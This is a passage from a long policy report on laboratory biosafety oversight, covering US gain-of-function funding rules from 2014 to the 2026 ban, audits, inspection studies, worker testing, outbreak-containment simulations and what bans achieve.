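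The main objection is that an ISO audit examines how an organisation manages risk rather than checking every valve and drain. An auditor at Pirbright would probably have noticed that no one had clear responsibility for the pipes, but it is much less certain that the auditor would have known they leaked. The laboratory also chooses and pays its auditor, which creates a conflict of interest much like Defra's. Safety staff who already fill in forms for several regulators would have another set to complete, the kind of duplication that ABSA International warns against. Government inspectors could remove some of this duplication by accepting a recent certificate in place of part of their own visit, provided they repeated a random sample of the private audits to check the results.

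## How are the riskiest experiments reviewed or banned?

In addition to licences and inspections, which govern how a laboratory handles a pathogen, there are rules on which experiments it may do, because some are considered too dangerous at any level of containment. In the United States, the government applies these rules mostly by refusing to fund an experiment or by funding it only after a special review.

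According to the Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research with Pathogens*, critics of gain-of-function research on dangerous pathogens fear an escape. They also argue that the research has not produced vaccines or drugs and that methods such as computer modelling could work just as well. Supporters think it helps scientists predict how viruses will evolve and design vaccines in time. Since 2014, US policy has moved towards the critics, first with a pause, then reviews, and now a ban.

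### From a pause to a ban

The government first tried to control these experiments after they were finished. In 2011 a federal advisory board recommended that journals leave some details out of Fouchier's ferret study and a similar one by Yoshihiro Kawaoka's group at the University of Wisconsin–Madison. Undark's *The Long, Contentious Battle to Regulate Gain-of-Function Work* (2024) describes how that compromise proved unworkable, which left the board to choose between publishing the papers in full and not publishing them at all. In March 2012 it chose full publication. The same month the government adopted a policy aimed at an earlier stage, which told agencies to look out for seven kinds of experiment on 15 pathogens and toxins.

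The funding pause of October 2014 lasted until December 2017, when a review framework replaced it. Under this framework, staff at a funding agency had to refer a project to a committee at the Department of Health and Human Services if they expected it to make a potential pandemic pathogen more contagious or more harmful. The framework exempted vaccine production and the tracking of natural strains.

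The committee saw only a few projects in its first five years because it reviewed only those that staff referred to it. In 2023 the Government Accountability Office found that the department had never defined how likely a dangerous result had to be before staff referred a project. The NIH had also decided that experiments it funded on bat coronaviruses in Wuhan did not qualify, since nobody had shown that those viruses could infect people.

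Concern about the Wuhan experiments helped bring about the May 2024 policy. The policy widened the range of studies that needed special review, though less than an earlier proposal would have, according to the University of Nebraska Medical Center's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024). Zimmer and Mueller (2024) reported in the *New York Times* that it replaced a short list of pathogens with broad categories that included threats to crops and livestock, and gave agencies a year to prepare. Tom Inglesby, who had estimated the risk with Lipsitch ten years earlier, told them it was "a big and important step forward".

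The 2024 policy hardly took effect. Its year of preparation ended on 6 May 2025, but the day before, President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, which suspended federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" and called for a new policy within 120 days. On 7 May, NIH (2025) rescinded its rules for applying the 2024 policy, which had been due to begin a day earlier. NIH also stopped accepting applications for the work the order described (*Implementation Update*, 2025). NIH (2025) then gave grant holders until 30 June to search their own projects for such work, and the agriculture department, USDA (2025), set a similar deadline of 27 June. The new policy is dated 20 July 2026, more than ten months after the order's deadline.

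| Rule | Pathogens covered | Effect on the riskiest work | Who judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 pause | Influenza, SARS and MERS viruses | No new funding | Funding agency |
| 2017 framework | Potential pandemic pathogens | Special review | Health department committee, if the funding agency refers the project |
| 2024 policy | Broad categories, including threats to crops and livestock | Special review | Institution, then funding agency |
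| 2025 order | Any infectious agent or toxin that can cause disease | Funding suspended | Funding agency |
| 2026 policy | Any biological agent that can cause harm | Funding ban, with review of uncertain cases | Researcher, institution, funding agency and a federal review body |

### What the 2026 policy prohibits

Under the U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), no federal agency may fund dangerous gain-of-function research at home or abroad. Research falls into this category if it meets two conditions. The first is that it seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving at least one of seven outcomes:

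1. making a biological agent more harmful, which includes creating mirror organisms (microbes built from mirror images of the molecules in natural life)
2. disrupting useful immunity or the effect of a vaccine
3. making the agent resistant to useful drugs or preventive treatments, or harder to detect
4. making it more stable, more contagious or easier to spread
5. changing which species or tissues it infects
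6. making people, animals or plants more susceptible to it
7. creating or re-creating an eradicated or extinct agent.

The second condition is that the research could have "significant negative societal consequences", such as an outbreak that overwhelms hospitals or a disease that shuts down farm exports.

The seven outcomes are almost the same as the seven kinds of experiment in the 2012 policy. That policy required only a review, and only for work with 15 listed agents. The current policy bans such experiments and has no list of agents. A biological agent is any microorganism, toxin or infectious material that can harm a person, an animal, a plant, food, equipment or the environment.

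A lot of ordinary research meets the first condition. Adapting a human virus to mice, for instance, changes which species it infects, and laboratories do this routinely to test vaccines. The second condition therefore has to separate dangerous work from routine work, but it specifies no number of cases, deaths or dollars.

Uncertain projects go into a middle category, "potential" dangerous gain-of-function research, which agencies may fund after a federal review. A project's category depends on how likely experts would consider an outcome. The project needs no special review if they think the outcome is technically possible but highly unlikely, needs one if they see a "non-trivial likelihood", and is banned if the risk is "substantial". The policy does not define the boundary between non-trivial and substantial.

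The policy is also unclear about the role of benefits. A footnote calls for weighing the value of research that contributes to vaccines and drugs against the harm it might do, but the opening paragraph describes the banned work as something nobody should do "in any circumstance". Reviewers could reasonably disagree about whether a large benefit can take a project out of the banned category.

The seventh outcome bars federal funding for re-creating the 1918 influenza virus, although registered laboratories may still hold it. The ban less clearly covers thawing an old sample of a strain that no longer circulates, since the laboratory would not be creating anything. Someone probably thawed such a sample before the 1977 pandemic.

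### One proposal from start to finish

Suppose a university team wants federal money to find out whether a seasonal influenza virus could become resistant to a new antiviral drug. Doctors would want to know this before relying on the drug, but resistance to a useful treatment is the third outcome on the list.

The lead researcher must first classify the project. She might argue that a drug still in trials is not yet "clinically useful", or that her team is testing for resistance, not seeking it. She must also judge how much harm a resistant strain could do. In 2008 a seasonal influenza strain resistant to Tamiflu, the most widely used influenza drug, spread naturally around the world without overwhelming hospitals. This suggests that the harm might be limited, though the next strain might be worse. She could defend classifying the project as no concern, potential or prohibited, and she must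 attest to her choice in writing.

If she picks "potential", she and her university's review panel write a first analysis of risks and benefits before she applies. The panel needs at least five members with enough expertise in the life sciences to judge the work, none with a conflict of interest. The policy encourages universities to include local residents and members of the biosafety committee, but it does not require any outsiders, whereas the rules for biosafety committees do. A designated university official then certifies, under penalty of law, that the application is accurate.

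The funding agency checks the researcher's attestation. If it is considering funding the project, it asks her and the panel for a full assessment and a plan to reduce the risk. The plan must change the experiment so that none of the banned research happens, perhaps by using a weakened strain that could not spread between people. Doing the banned research more carefully is not enough. The plan must also cover computer security, access to the laboratory and advance notice to journals.

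The agency passes these documents to the new federal review body, which should answer within 90 days "to the extent practicable". For public health emergencies or matters critical to national security, agency heads can ask for an expedited review, which should take no more than 30 days. The body's members are officials and experts in fields from microbiology to law enforcement. The body gives the agency a recommendation, and the agency makes the decision.

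If the team gets its grant, the university panel checks at least once a year that the team is following the plan. If the experiments produce a variant that might make the work count as dangerous research, the researcher must stop at once and notify the university and the agency within 24 hours.

If she had answered "no concern", her application would have gone through the normal process unless agency staff disagreed or auditors picked it. An honest researcher with a borderline project therefore has reasons to give either answer, because "potential" means months of extra review and a wrong "no concern" could end her career.

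### Audits and penalties

The review body may audit at random up to 25 per cent of each year's negative attestations, in which researchers state that their work is not of the dangerous kind. The policy sets no minimum, so a short-staffed body could audit none and still comply. The policy also does not define an audit. If an audit consisted only of rereading the application, it would catch a misclassified proposal but not a laboratory doing something different from what it proposed.

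Suppose researchers misclassify 20 out of 10,000 proposals. Randomly auditing 25 per cent would take 2,500 reviews and reach five of the 20 on average. Auditing 1 per cent would take 100 reviews but have an 82 per cent chance (0.99^20) of missing all 20. Random audits therefore need many reviews to find rare mistakes. If 500 of the 10,000 proposals involved pathogens and all the mistakes were among them, checking those 500 would find every mistake with a fifth as many reviews as the 25 per cent audit.

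Random audits can measure how often researchers misclassify their experiments. Nobody knows that rate now, and it would show whether a system based on self-assessment works. The review body must publish a yearly report on its recommendations, but the policy does not require it to publish its audit findings.

Agency staff will have to catch most mistakes earlier, when they read the attestations. The 2017 framework relied on the same staff to spot risky projects, and they referred very few. They now have a written answer from each researcher to check, and outside auditors may check the staff's work, so they have more reason to be careful.

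A researcher or institution that breaks the rules can lose current federal funding and become ineligible for federal life sciences money for up to five years. These penalties apply both to deliberately false attestations and to failures to recognise and report dangerous research that arose unexpectedly. An agency may treat one researcher's violation as the institution's own, so a single laboratory could put a whole university's grants at risk.

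Every grant must also make compliance "material" to the government's decision to pay. Under the False Claims Act, anyone who knowingly lies about something material to get federal money can owe three times the government's loss. A private person can sue on the government's behalf and keep a share of the money recovered. A technician who knows that an attestation is false therefore has a financial reason to come forward, which may deter false attestations more than the audits do.

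### What agencies have issued

The policy is formally in force, but most of the system it describes is not yet operating. The agencies were supposed to set up the federal review body within 90 days, by 18 October 2026. Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese translation of an article in *Science*, gives the date as 26 October, 90 days after the policy's public release on 28 July. The list of foreign institutions and people whose work abroad cannot receive federal funding was due on 17 November.

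One section of the policy gives funding agencies 120 days, until 17 November 2026, to issue guidance to research institutions. Another gives department heads 180 days, until 16 January 2027, to issue guidance for their own agencies. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) uses the 120-day deadline. On 16 November, Harvard Medical School still listed the policy as a future change and recorded no NIH guidance.

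Institutions have until 16 January to set up their review panels, appoint the responsible official and train their researchers. If the guidance came out on the November deadline, they would have 60 days. Until the guidance and the review body both exist, the suspension ordered in 2025 continues, and projects the NIH has already identified as potentially dangerous stay paused.

### A permanent board instead

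The main alternative in Congress is the Risky Research Review Act, which would create a permanent Life Sciences Research Security Board outside the funding agencies. The board would have nine members: an executive director, five scientists, two national security experts and a biosafety expert. All but the executive director would come from outside government. No agency could fund high-risk research without the board's approval.

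| | Review body in the 2026 policy | Board in the bill |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | White House policy, which a later president can replace | Act of Congress |
| Who sets it up | The agencies that fund the research | Congress, with members appointed by the president |
| Members | Officials and other experts | Mostly experts from outside government |
| Force of its findings | Recommendation | Binding on the agency |

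Senator Rand Paul of Kentucky introduced the bill in 2024. Its original text defined gain-of-function research as work with the potential to make a potential pandemic pathogen more transmissible or more virulent. That definition is much narrower than the seven outcomes and would have left out most work on crop diseases or tuberculosis, though the board would also have ruled on other high-risk research. A Senate committee replaced that text, and the bill lapsed when that Congress ended. Paul introduced it again in 2025. The White House went ahead with its own review body in July 2026 without such a law. The bill will lapse again if it does not pass before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

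A permanent board would make the rules more stable. Universities spent a year preparing for the 2024 policy, but the government dropped it as it took effect, and the next president could do the same to the 2026 policy. The board would also separate those who judge the research from those who want to fund it. Congress did this for nuclear power in 1974, when it split up the Atomic Energy Commission, which had both promoted and regulated the industry.

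But presidential appointments would expose the board to political pressure, and a poorly drafted definition would be harder to correct in a law than in a policy. Under the bill, researchers would still make the first decision about whether their own work was high-risk, so the board could rule only on proposals that reached it.

### State bans and rules abroad

In 2023, Florida banned research that is reasonably likely to create a more contagious or more virulent potential pandemic pathogen. The ban applies regardless of who funds the research, so it covers privately funded work that the federal policy does not. Legislators in Wisconsin, where Kawaoka works, considered a similar ban for universities the same year but did not pass it. States can close such gaps quickly, but a laboratory can avoid a state ban by moving to another state.

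Other countries rely more on licensing and on the judgement of researchers and their institutions than on lists of forbidden outcomes. Germany's national academy of sciences and main research funder have encouraged universities to set up ethics committees for research that others could misuse, and these committees mostly give advice. China's Biosecurity Law, in force since 2021, sorts biotechnology research by risk and requires official approval or registration for the riskier kinds. This is closer to the American system, but it controls research through permission rather than funding.

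In 2012 the Dutch government used its export controls to make Fouchier apply for a licence before sending his ferret paper to an American journal. A court upheld the requirement the next year, but an appeal court set that ruling aside in 2015 without deciding whether the law covered scientific papers. Like the American board in 2011, the Dutch authorities reviewed the work only after the laboratory had done it.

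### Too loose or too strict?

Marc Lipsitch has argued for tighter control of this research since 2014. He gave the 2025 order cautious support, according to the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health, while other scientists called its wording vague and too broad. SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) quotes him as saying that the ways agencies could apply the 2026 policy "range from too permissive to too restrictive".

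Agency staff have read past rules both too narrowly and too broadly. They read the 2017 framework so narrowly that hardly any project reached the committee. They read the 2025 order very broadly, and Huxiu reports that about half of the 40 projects the NIH suspended under it involved tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and can be treated with antibiotics. The 2026 policy keeps the order's seven outcomes and still relies on agency staff to interpret them.

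Gigi Gronvall, an immunologist and biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins University, thinks the government wants "to put a chill on all kinds of research" on infectious disease. ASPR, the health department's preparedness office, denies this in *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), which states that the policy is not meant to impede basic or applied research. Gronvall also makes a practical objection that doesn't depend on the government's motives, which outsiders can't easily judge. Researchers often do an experiment because they cannot predict what it will produce. The policy makes them forecast the result, and it can punish them for failing to recognise a dangerous one. The 24-hour reporting rule helps only researchers who notice the danger in time.

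ASM, formerly the American Society for Microbiology, said that the policy defines its categories broadly and that shutting down such research would weaken the country's response to outbreaks, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*. Allen Segal, ASM's chief strategy officer, welcomed the effort to hold foreign laboratories to American standards but would rather invest in facilities and training at home than prohibit research. Better training would make infections less likely, but an engineered virus would be just as contagious once a worker caught it. A ban on the few experiments that might create a new pandemic strain addresses a danger that training can only reduce.

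Critics quoted by Infection Control Today (2026) asked what gap another oversight committee would fill and who would choose its members. One gap is that the 2017 framework depended on funding agencies to refer their own projects, as NIH director Jay Bhattacharya has pointed out in defence of the policy. The second question is harder to answer, because the agencies that fund the research will set up the committee, although the policy calls for the members' names and a declaration that they have no conflicts of interest.

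In NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), Bhattacharya presented the policy as the first explicit prohibition of this research. ASPR describes it as a single clear standard that replaces several complex and subjective ones. It is a single standard but not yet a clear one, because "substantial risk" and "significant" consequences are as subjective as anything in the older rules.

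The agencies could clarify the standard in their guidance, which has to define review standards anyway. The most useful addition would be worked examples showing which of the three categories applies to real kinds of project, such as adapting a human virus to mice or testing for drug resistance in tuberculosis. The review body could add more examples each year by publishing its reasoning on difficult cases, with sensitive details removed.

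## How much could these measures lower the risk?

Nobody knows how much licensing, inspections or funding bans lower the yearly risk of a laboratory-caused pandemic. Williams and colleagues report that there are no data on which biosafety measures work best or which give the most protection for their cost. Official guidance relies on expert opinion and analogies with aviation and nuclear power. Accident investigations are of limited help because they cover only the few accidents that people noticed, and the unnoticed ones may be different.

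Some of the gaps in the evidence are very basic. Casagrande (2019), in *Federal Funding for Biosafety Research Is Critically Needed*, notes that European and American laboratories use different containment equipment for viruses that spread between people, and that nobody has data on whether the difference matters. Safety specialists suspect that many workers contaminate themselves while taking off gloves and masks, as hospital staff do, but nobody has proved it or shown that a second pair of gloves would help. Rules without evidence can also do harm. According to *The Biosafety Research Road Map*, a project of WHO, Chatham House and the World Organization for Animal Health, unnecessary measures can overburden and distract staff, and unsound ones can make them feel safer than they are.

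The accident rates from American records already include any effect of the existing rules, because inspectors visit those laboratories at least every three years. No comparable group of unregulated laboratories keeps records, so nobody can work out what the rules have achieved so far. The available evidence concerns what new or stronger measures might add, and each piece covers one step between laboratory and pandemic. Forecasters expected safeguards to cut the risk of a human-caused epidemic by about two-thirds, but those safeguards were aimed at amateurs using AI models, not at licensed laboratories.

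### Human error, training and equipment

Most laboratory accidents start with a person's mistake. Klotz (2019), in *Human error in high-biocontainment labs*, blames human error for 594 of the 749 incidents (79 per cent) that select-agent laboratories reported between 2009 and 2015. The share was 67 per cent in 128 detailed reports that the NIH received from BSL-3 laboratories. Garbuglia and colleagues put the share due to procedural errors at 69 per cent in Blacksell and colleagues' worldwide list, though one salmonella outbreak among students and staff makes up more than a third of the infections on that list.

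Klotz defines human error broadly, to include needle pricks, dropped containers, bites from laboratory animals, work outside a safety cabinet and departures from written procedures. Even so, equipment that never failed would prevent only a fifth to a third of the incidents. Klotz concludes that no laboratory design, however advanced, will prevent escapes. He was arguing against Fouchier, whose description of his Rotterdam laboratory was mostly about its mechanical systems.

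Equipment can also make a mistake harmless. Klotz suggests, for example, blunt plastic needles for moving liquids between containers, since only injections need sharp ones, and carts so that people don't have to carry samples by hand. An inspector could check for both in a few minutes. Other accidents are too odd to anticipate with a rule. In one report, a researcher closed a centrifuge lid on a wrench, which jumped and knocked a plate of samples onto the bench, spilling about half of the contents.

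There is little evidence that more training would reduce human error in laboratories that already train their staff. The laboratories that sent Klotz's incident reports to the NIH described training much like Rotterdam's and had infections anyway. *Laboratory-acquired infections in Canada from 2016 to 2021* (El Jaouhari, Striha and colleagues, 2022) examined nine incidents that led to infections and found that most of the people affected were highly educated and had years of experience with pathogens. Experience may still help, because experienced people may do most of the work with pathogens and so have most of the infections even if they are more careful than beginners. To find out, researchers would need to know how many hours each group works, which the NIH's draft incident form leaves out.

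Human error may also account for a different share of infections than of incidents. Of the 11 infections that Klotz described from the NIH reports (he later counted 13), laboratories traced three to a human error and never explained the other eight. A pandemic would most likely start with an unexplained infection, because a worker who knows about an accident can go into quarantine.

Failing to kill a pathogen before taking it out of containment was the mistake with by far the strongest link to outbreaks in the accident record since 1900. The Federal Select Agent Program had identified 10 such incidents, and the Government Accountability Office found 11 more. A US Defense Department laboratory sent live anthrax bacteria to almost 200 laboratories over 12 years, believing they were dead. A rule that no sample may leave containment until a test shows the pathogen is dead would address this error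 directly, and such a test could have prevented the Beijing outbreak of 2004. Nobody routinely collects data on these failures, so the size of the benefit is unknown, but this rule has a better case than most.

Casagrande proposes looking at people rather than procedures. In many activities, about 20 per cent of the causes produce 80 per cent of the effects. If 20 per cent of laboratory workers caused 80 per cent of accidents, he argues, retraining them or barring them from the most dangerous pathogens would cut the risk by 80 per cent. The cut would be 75 per cent if the other workers took over their work. Casagrande's premise is untested, and testing it with accident records could easily give misleading results. If 1,000 workers have ten accidents in a year, no more than 1 per cent of them can account for all the accidents, even if everyone is equally careful. Telling careless workers from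 unlucky ones would take many years of records, or direct observation of people at work, which Casagrande also recommends.

### Do inspections prevent accidents?

No one has run an experiment on laboratory inspections, but economists have studied inspections of other workplaces. In California, the state safety agency chose some workplaces in high-injury industries at random for inspection. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 of them with 409 similar workplaces that the agency had not chosen. Relative to the comparison group, injuries fell by 9.4 per cent (margin of error 2 to 18 per cent) and the cost of injuries fell by 26 per cent (8 to 51 per cent). The researchers found no sign that inspected firms lost sales or jobs.

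The study is not quite a randomised experiment, despite its title. The researchers did not have the list from which the agency selected firms for inspection, so they built their own comparison group by matching firms by industry and region. For this reason, *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss*, the US Department of Labor's review of the study, rates the evidence as moderate.

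A later study used inspections that the federal Occupational Safety and Health Administration had assigned at random to dangerous workplaces between 2001 and 2010. Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2023), in *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting*, estimate that each inspection prevented 2.4 serious injuries over five years, a 9 per cent reduction. But the analysis the researchers had committed to in advance gave a weaker result. *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections*, a summary by Arnold Ventures, which funded the study, reports that inspected workplaces had 4 per cent fewer serious injuries over four years, and chance alone could produce an effect that large about 7 per cent of the time. That estimate doesn't adjust for the 24 per cent of unchosen workplaces that inspectors visited within three years anyway, which probably explains part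 of the gap between the two estimates.

Other studies also found a benefit, but they differ on its size. Schubert, Bolm-Audorff and colleagues (2026), in *Scoping review on the effect of labour inspections*, pooled 12 studies and found 25 per cent fewer injuries at inspected workplaces. The two newest studies, one of them the federal lottery, gave a reduction of 11 per cent. Results varied far more between studies than chance can explain, so the average does not reliably predict the effect in any particular industry. Inspections seemed to work better when inspectors issued orders or the penalties were high, but the American select agent program seldom penalises anyone.

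This evidence suggests that inspections prevent between a few per cent and a quarter of ordinary injuries, but that range may not apply to infections. Schubert's group found no study of how inspections affect occupational diseases, which include laboratory-acquired infections. An inspector can see an unguarded machine, and the owner learns at once when it injures somebody, whereas an infection may go unnoticed and its source may never be found.

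#### More inspections or better ones

Laboratories that hold select agents already get regular inspections, and an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests that adding more may achieve little. For *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the state's pollution regulator to double the inspection rate at some industrial plants, assigning the extra visits at random. The plants complied only slightly better. The regulator's own inspections, which targeted the plants it suspected were dirtiest, cut pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones.

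This agrees with the American evidence, since the federal lottery covered only workplaces with high injury rates. Johnson and colleagues calculate that better targeting could have prevented up to twice as many injuries. A laboratory regulator would need a way to tell which laboratories are dangerous. Recorded accidents are a poor guide, because a laboratory that reports honestly looks worse than one that hides its mistakes. Better guides would be the pathogens a laboratory holds, the procedures it uses and the faults inspectors have found before.

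#### Who pays the auditor

Inspections and audits also depend on whether inspectors and auditors report what they find. In Gujarat, heavily polluting plants must have a private auditor measure their emissions every year, and each plant usually chooses and pays its own. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement in a study of 473 plants, randomly assigning about half of them to it.

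The researchers assigned auditors to those plants at random and paid the auditors a flat fee from a central fund. Independent engineers repeated 20 per cent of the measurements without warning, and in the second year the auditors whose readings most closely matched the engineers' earned more. The other plants stayed under the old system, where the average price of an audit was about half the new fee and less than it would cost to take all the measurements properly.

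Under the old system, 29 per cent of audits wrongly reported pollution readings as within the legal limit, often just below it. The new system cut such false reports by 80 per cent. The plants then reduced their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, a modest fall concentrated among the dirtiest plants. The experiment introduced the random assignment, the fee, the repeat measurements and the bonus together, so it can't show which mattered most.

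Laboratories that seek an ISO 35001 certificate hire their own auditors, as the plants in Gujarat did. The experiment there supports having a funder or regulator assign and pay the auditors, and repeating a random sample of their checks, though laboratory safety is harder to measure twice than pollution. A second auditor can recheck air pressure, filter performance, stored samples and whether supposedly dead material is really dead, but not whether staff report their accidents. The researchers caution that their results may not apply to other industries or countries.

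#### From common accidents to rare ones

Inspections that reduced laboratory accidents by 10 per cent might reduce the risk of a pandemic by a different amount. Williams and colleagues see major incidents as the end of a chain of milder faults that come from slipping standards. If they are right, inspections that get laboratories to fix small faults also make disasters less likely. But some disasters have causes that counting small accidents would not reveal. The fault at Pirbright, for example, was in the drains, and preventing accidents with gloves and needles would not have fixed it.

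Testing directly whether stricter inspection reduces laboratory infections would take impossibly long. Suppose regulators inspected half of the 230 registered American institutions more strictly and left the other half under current rules. If each institution had a 0.25 per cent chance of an infection each year, the half under current rules would have about 0.3 infections a year. To detect a 10 per cent reduction by the usual statistical standards, the trial would have to continue until that half had about 1,500 infections, which would take about 5,000 years.

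Minor releases are common enough to study in a trial of stricter inspections. Registered institutions reported 83 in 2024, or about 40 for each half of the trial. If stricter inspections cut releases by 30 per cent, the trial could probably detect the drop in about four years. The main difficulty is that stricter inspections might also lead laboratories to report more of their accidents, which would hide the benefit. Independent checks, like the repeat measurements in Gujarat, could help correct for this.

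### Testing workers before they spread an infection

Cohen and colleagues used their simulated community of 1,000 people to study the effects of routinely testing its 20 laboratory workers. Each person has eight close contacts on average, and a few have many more. The model simulates the virus's spread day by day, starting with one infected worker.

The researchers simulated 192 versions of the testing programme, running each one 1,000 times. The versions differed in how many tests workers took each week (zero to seven), how likely a test was to detect an infection at its peak (50 to 100 per cent), and how long positive workers waited before isolating (zero to three days). The tests were less sensitive early in an infection and in people who never developed symptoms. After the first positive result, all the workers switched to daily testing.

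The table shows the chance that the first infection grows into an outbreak of 50 or more. In the pessimistic case, tests catch 50 per cent of infections at their peak and isolation takes two days. In the optimistic case, tests catch 80 per cent and isolation takes one day.

| Tests per week | Pessimistic case | Optimistic case |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42% | 42% |
| One | 30% | 20% |
| Two | 24% | 16% |
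| Five | 19% | 12% |

Most of the benefit of testing comes from the first weekly test. In the optimistic case, it cuts the chance of an outbreak by about half, and four further tests a week remove only another eight percentage points. Across all the scenarios, each extra weekly test lowered the odds of an outbreak by about 20 per cent, while each day of delay before isolation raised them by about 15 per cent. A laboratory that has to choose between a slightly better test and more frequent testing should generally test more often.

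These reductions are relative. The model starts with a worker who is already infected, so it can't show how many outbreaks testing would prevent in a year. That depends on how often workers get infected, which nobody has measured well. At 0.25 infections per 100 laboratory-years, the rate from select-agent records, weekly testing in the optimistic case would prevent one outbreak of 50 or more in about 1,800 laboratory-years. At 2.8 per 100, the rate from the NIH reports, it would prevent one in about 160. Testing halves the risk in both cases, but it prevents about eleven times as many outbreaks at the higher infection rate.

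About a third of the outbreaks that reached 50 infections were still growing at the end of the simulation. The others were not necessarily under control, because an outbreak in a community of only 1,000 people can stop growing when it runs out of people to infect. Testing might do more against a virus that spreads more slowly than the first COVID-19 strain, and less against one that spreads before tests can detect it.

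The model leaves out false alarms, which affect the cost of testing more than the protection it gives, and contact tracing and drugs, which would strengthen the protection. It also doesn't account for how testing might change behaviour. Williams and colleagues suggest that people are more likely to report an accident promptly if they expect monitoring to reveal it anyway. This would apply both to tests of individual workers and to wastewater tests like the ones that found the Dutch polio infection.

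Cohen's group thinks existing tests would be good enough for the coronaviruses and influenza viruses that matter most. These tests detect stretches of genetic material that usually stay the same even in altered strains. Boston University, which runs BSL-3 and BSL-4 laboratories, routinely tested staff there for COVID-19 caught outside work, so regular testing is practical at such laboratories.

Testing works only if the laboratory tests the right people for the right pathogen, a weakness that the simulation could not show. The Beijing student was studying a different virus, and the Singapore researcher caught SARS from a contaminated sample of West Nile virus. A programme that tested only those assigned to SARS research would have missed both. Fieldworkers could also catch a virus for which no test exists. A laboratory would get the best results by testing everyone in the building for every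 dangerous respiratory virus it stores.

### Containing an escape

If an infection reaches the community, health authorities can still try to stop it. Stefano Merler and three colleagues simulated such attempts for influenza in *Containing the accidental laboratory escape of potential pandemic influenza viruses*. They modelled the Dutch population, including households, schools, workplaces and commuting, and started the outbreak with one infected worker at a laboratory in Rotterdam. They counted an escape as contained if the disease died out within five months, with fewer than 1,000 cases.

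With no response, the chance of an outbreak was about 25 per cent if each case infected 1.1 others on average (an R of 1.1) and more than 80 per cent if R was above 2. In the simulated response, which began three days after the first warning, the authorities closed the laboratory, quarantined its workers' households, traced and isolated contacts, and shut 90 per cent of schools within 30 kilometres for three weeks. For viruses with an R below 1.5, these measures cut the chance of an outbreak to less than 10 per cent.

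The response usually needed little effort. The typical contained escape involved three infections and two traced contacts, although at an R of 1.5 a few required tracing 58 cases and isolating about 500 people. The political decision is harder, because a government would have to close schools across a region over a handful of cases, before anyone knew how dangerous the virus was.

Success in containing an outbreak depended mostly on how many infected contacts the authorities found and how quickly they acted. At a reproduction number (R) of 1.2, they could wait up to 30 days if they found more than 60 per cent of infected close contacts. At 1.5, they could wait up to ten days, but only if they found more than 80 per cent. For more contagious viruses, they had to act within three to five days. The response to SARS in Beijing in 2004 worked even though it began after almost four weeks, but a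 new influenza virus, which can spread before symptoms appear, would probably have been out of control by then.

The simulation therefore gives reason to doubt that a response would stop the most worrying viruses. The 1918 influenza had an R of about 1.8 or more, and Merler's group concluded that containment would be seriously compromised for such a strain. Their simulation did not include vaccines, which might not exist for an altered virus, or mass treatment with antiviral drugs, which might help but would be hard to organise in time.

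A laboratory's location also affects the risk. For viruses with an R below 1.5, an escape in rural Wales was three to five times less likely to cause an outbreak than one in London. Governments can't easily move existing laboratories, but licensing authorities could consider location for new ones, including the 18 BSL-4 laboratories under construction or planned in 2023. A rural site doesn't help if staff commute from a city, though, and the benefit would be smaller for more contagious viruses.

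Licensing could also speed up the response. Williams and colleagues suggest that health departments know which pathogens local laboratories hold. A doctor who sees an unusual pneumonia in a laboratory worker could then ask for the right test on the first day, which nobody did for the Beijing student.

Testing and containment work well together. In simulations with low values of R, containment almost always worked when the warning came early, so most failures were escapes that nobody detected. Routine testing would provide that early warning. Estimates of each measure's effect alone may therefore understate their combined effect, at least for viruses that spread slowly enough to be contained.

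### What a ban removes

A ban works differently from the other measures. It does not make an experiment safer. It stops the experiment, and with it every accident the experiment could have caused. It doesn't matter whether workers would have noticed an infection or whether the authorities would have responded in time. But a ban does nothing about the risk from all other research. Its effect is

**reduction in risk = share of the risk that the banned work carries × fraction of that work that actually stops.**

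If the banned experiments account for 80 per cent of the risk and half of them stop, the total risk falls by 40 per cent. If they account for 10 per cent, even a perfect ban can't lower the total risk by more than 10 per cent.

Nobody has measured what share of the risk a ban would remove, and existing estimates allow almost any answer. Klotz estimates that the 14 institutions working with the most worrying influenza strains together have a 0.51 per cent chance of causing a pandemic each year. Gryphon's figures, scaled up to the whole world, give 0.2 to 0.5 per cent a year for influenza and coronavirus laboratories in general. If both are right and the two groups don't overlap, a ban that stopped the 14 institutions' work would remove between 50 and 72 per cent of the combined risk.

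Klotz's figure depends on his guess that 15 per cent of escapes would cause a pandemic. If the altered strains spread between people no better than seasonal influenza does in Gryphon's model, only 0.4 per cent of escapes would. The 14 institutions would then account for 3 to 7 per cent of the risk, and a ban would make little difference. The case for a ban depends heavily on whether strains that spread between ferrets would also spread between people.

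The containment simulation also supports banning experiments that make viruses more contagious. In the simulation, public health measures worked reliably only for viruses with an R of 1.5 or less. These experiments could push a virus above that level, so banning them would keep more laboratory viruses within the range that a quick response can handle.

The 1977 pandemic probably began with a thawed old strain, so a ban on altering pathogens would not have stopped it, but rules for vaccine trials and for storing extinct strains might have.

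A narrow ban can also restrict less research than a broad rule. Klotz stresses that the work he worries about is a very small part of pathogen research and that most of the rest should continue without unnecessary regulation. He would still allow some of the worrying work, but only in special laboratories where workers may not go home until it is certain they are not infected. In theory, this would prevent spread outside the laboratory almost as completely as a ban, because infected workers would have no contact with the public. It would still depend on workers obeying the rule and on tests good enough to show that they are not infected.

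### Combining the measures

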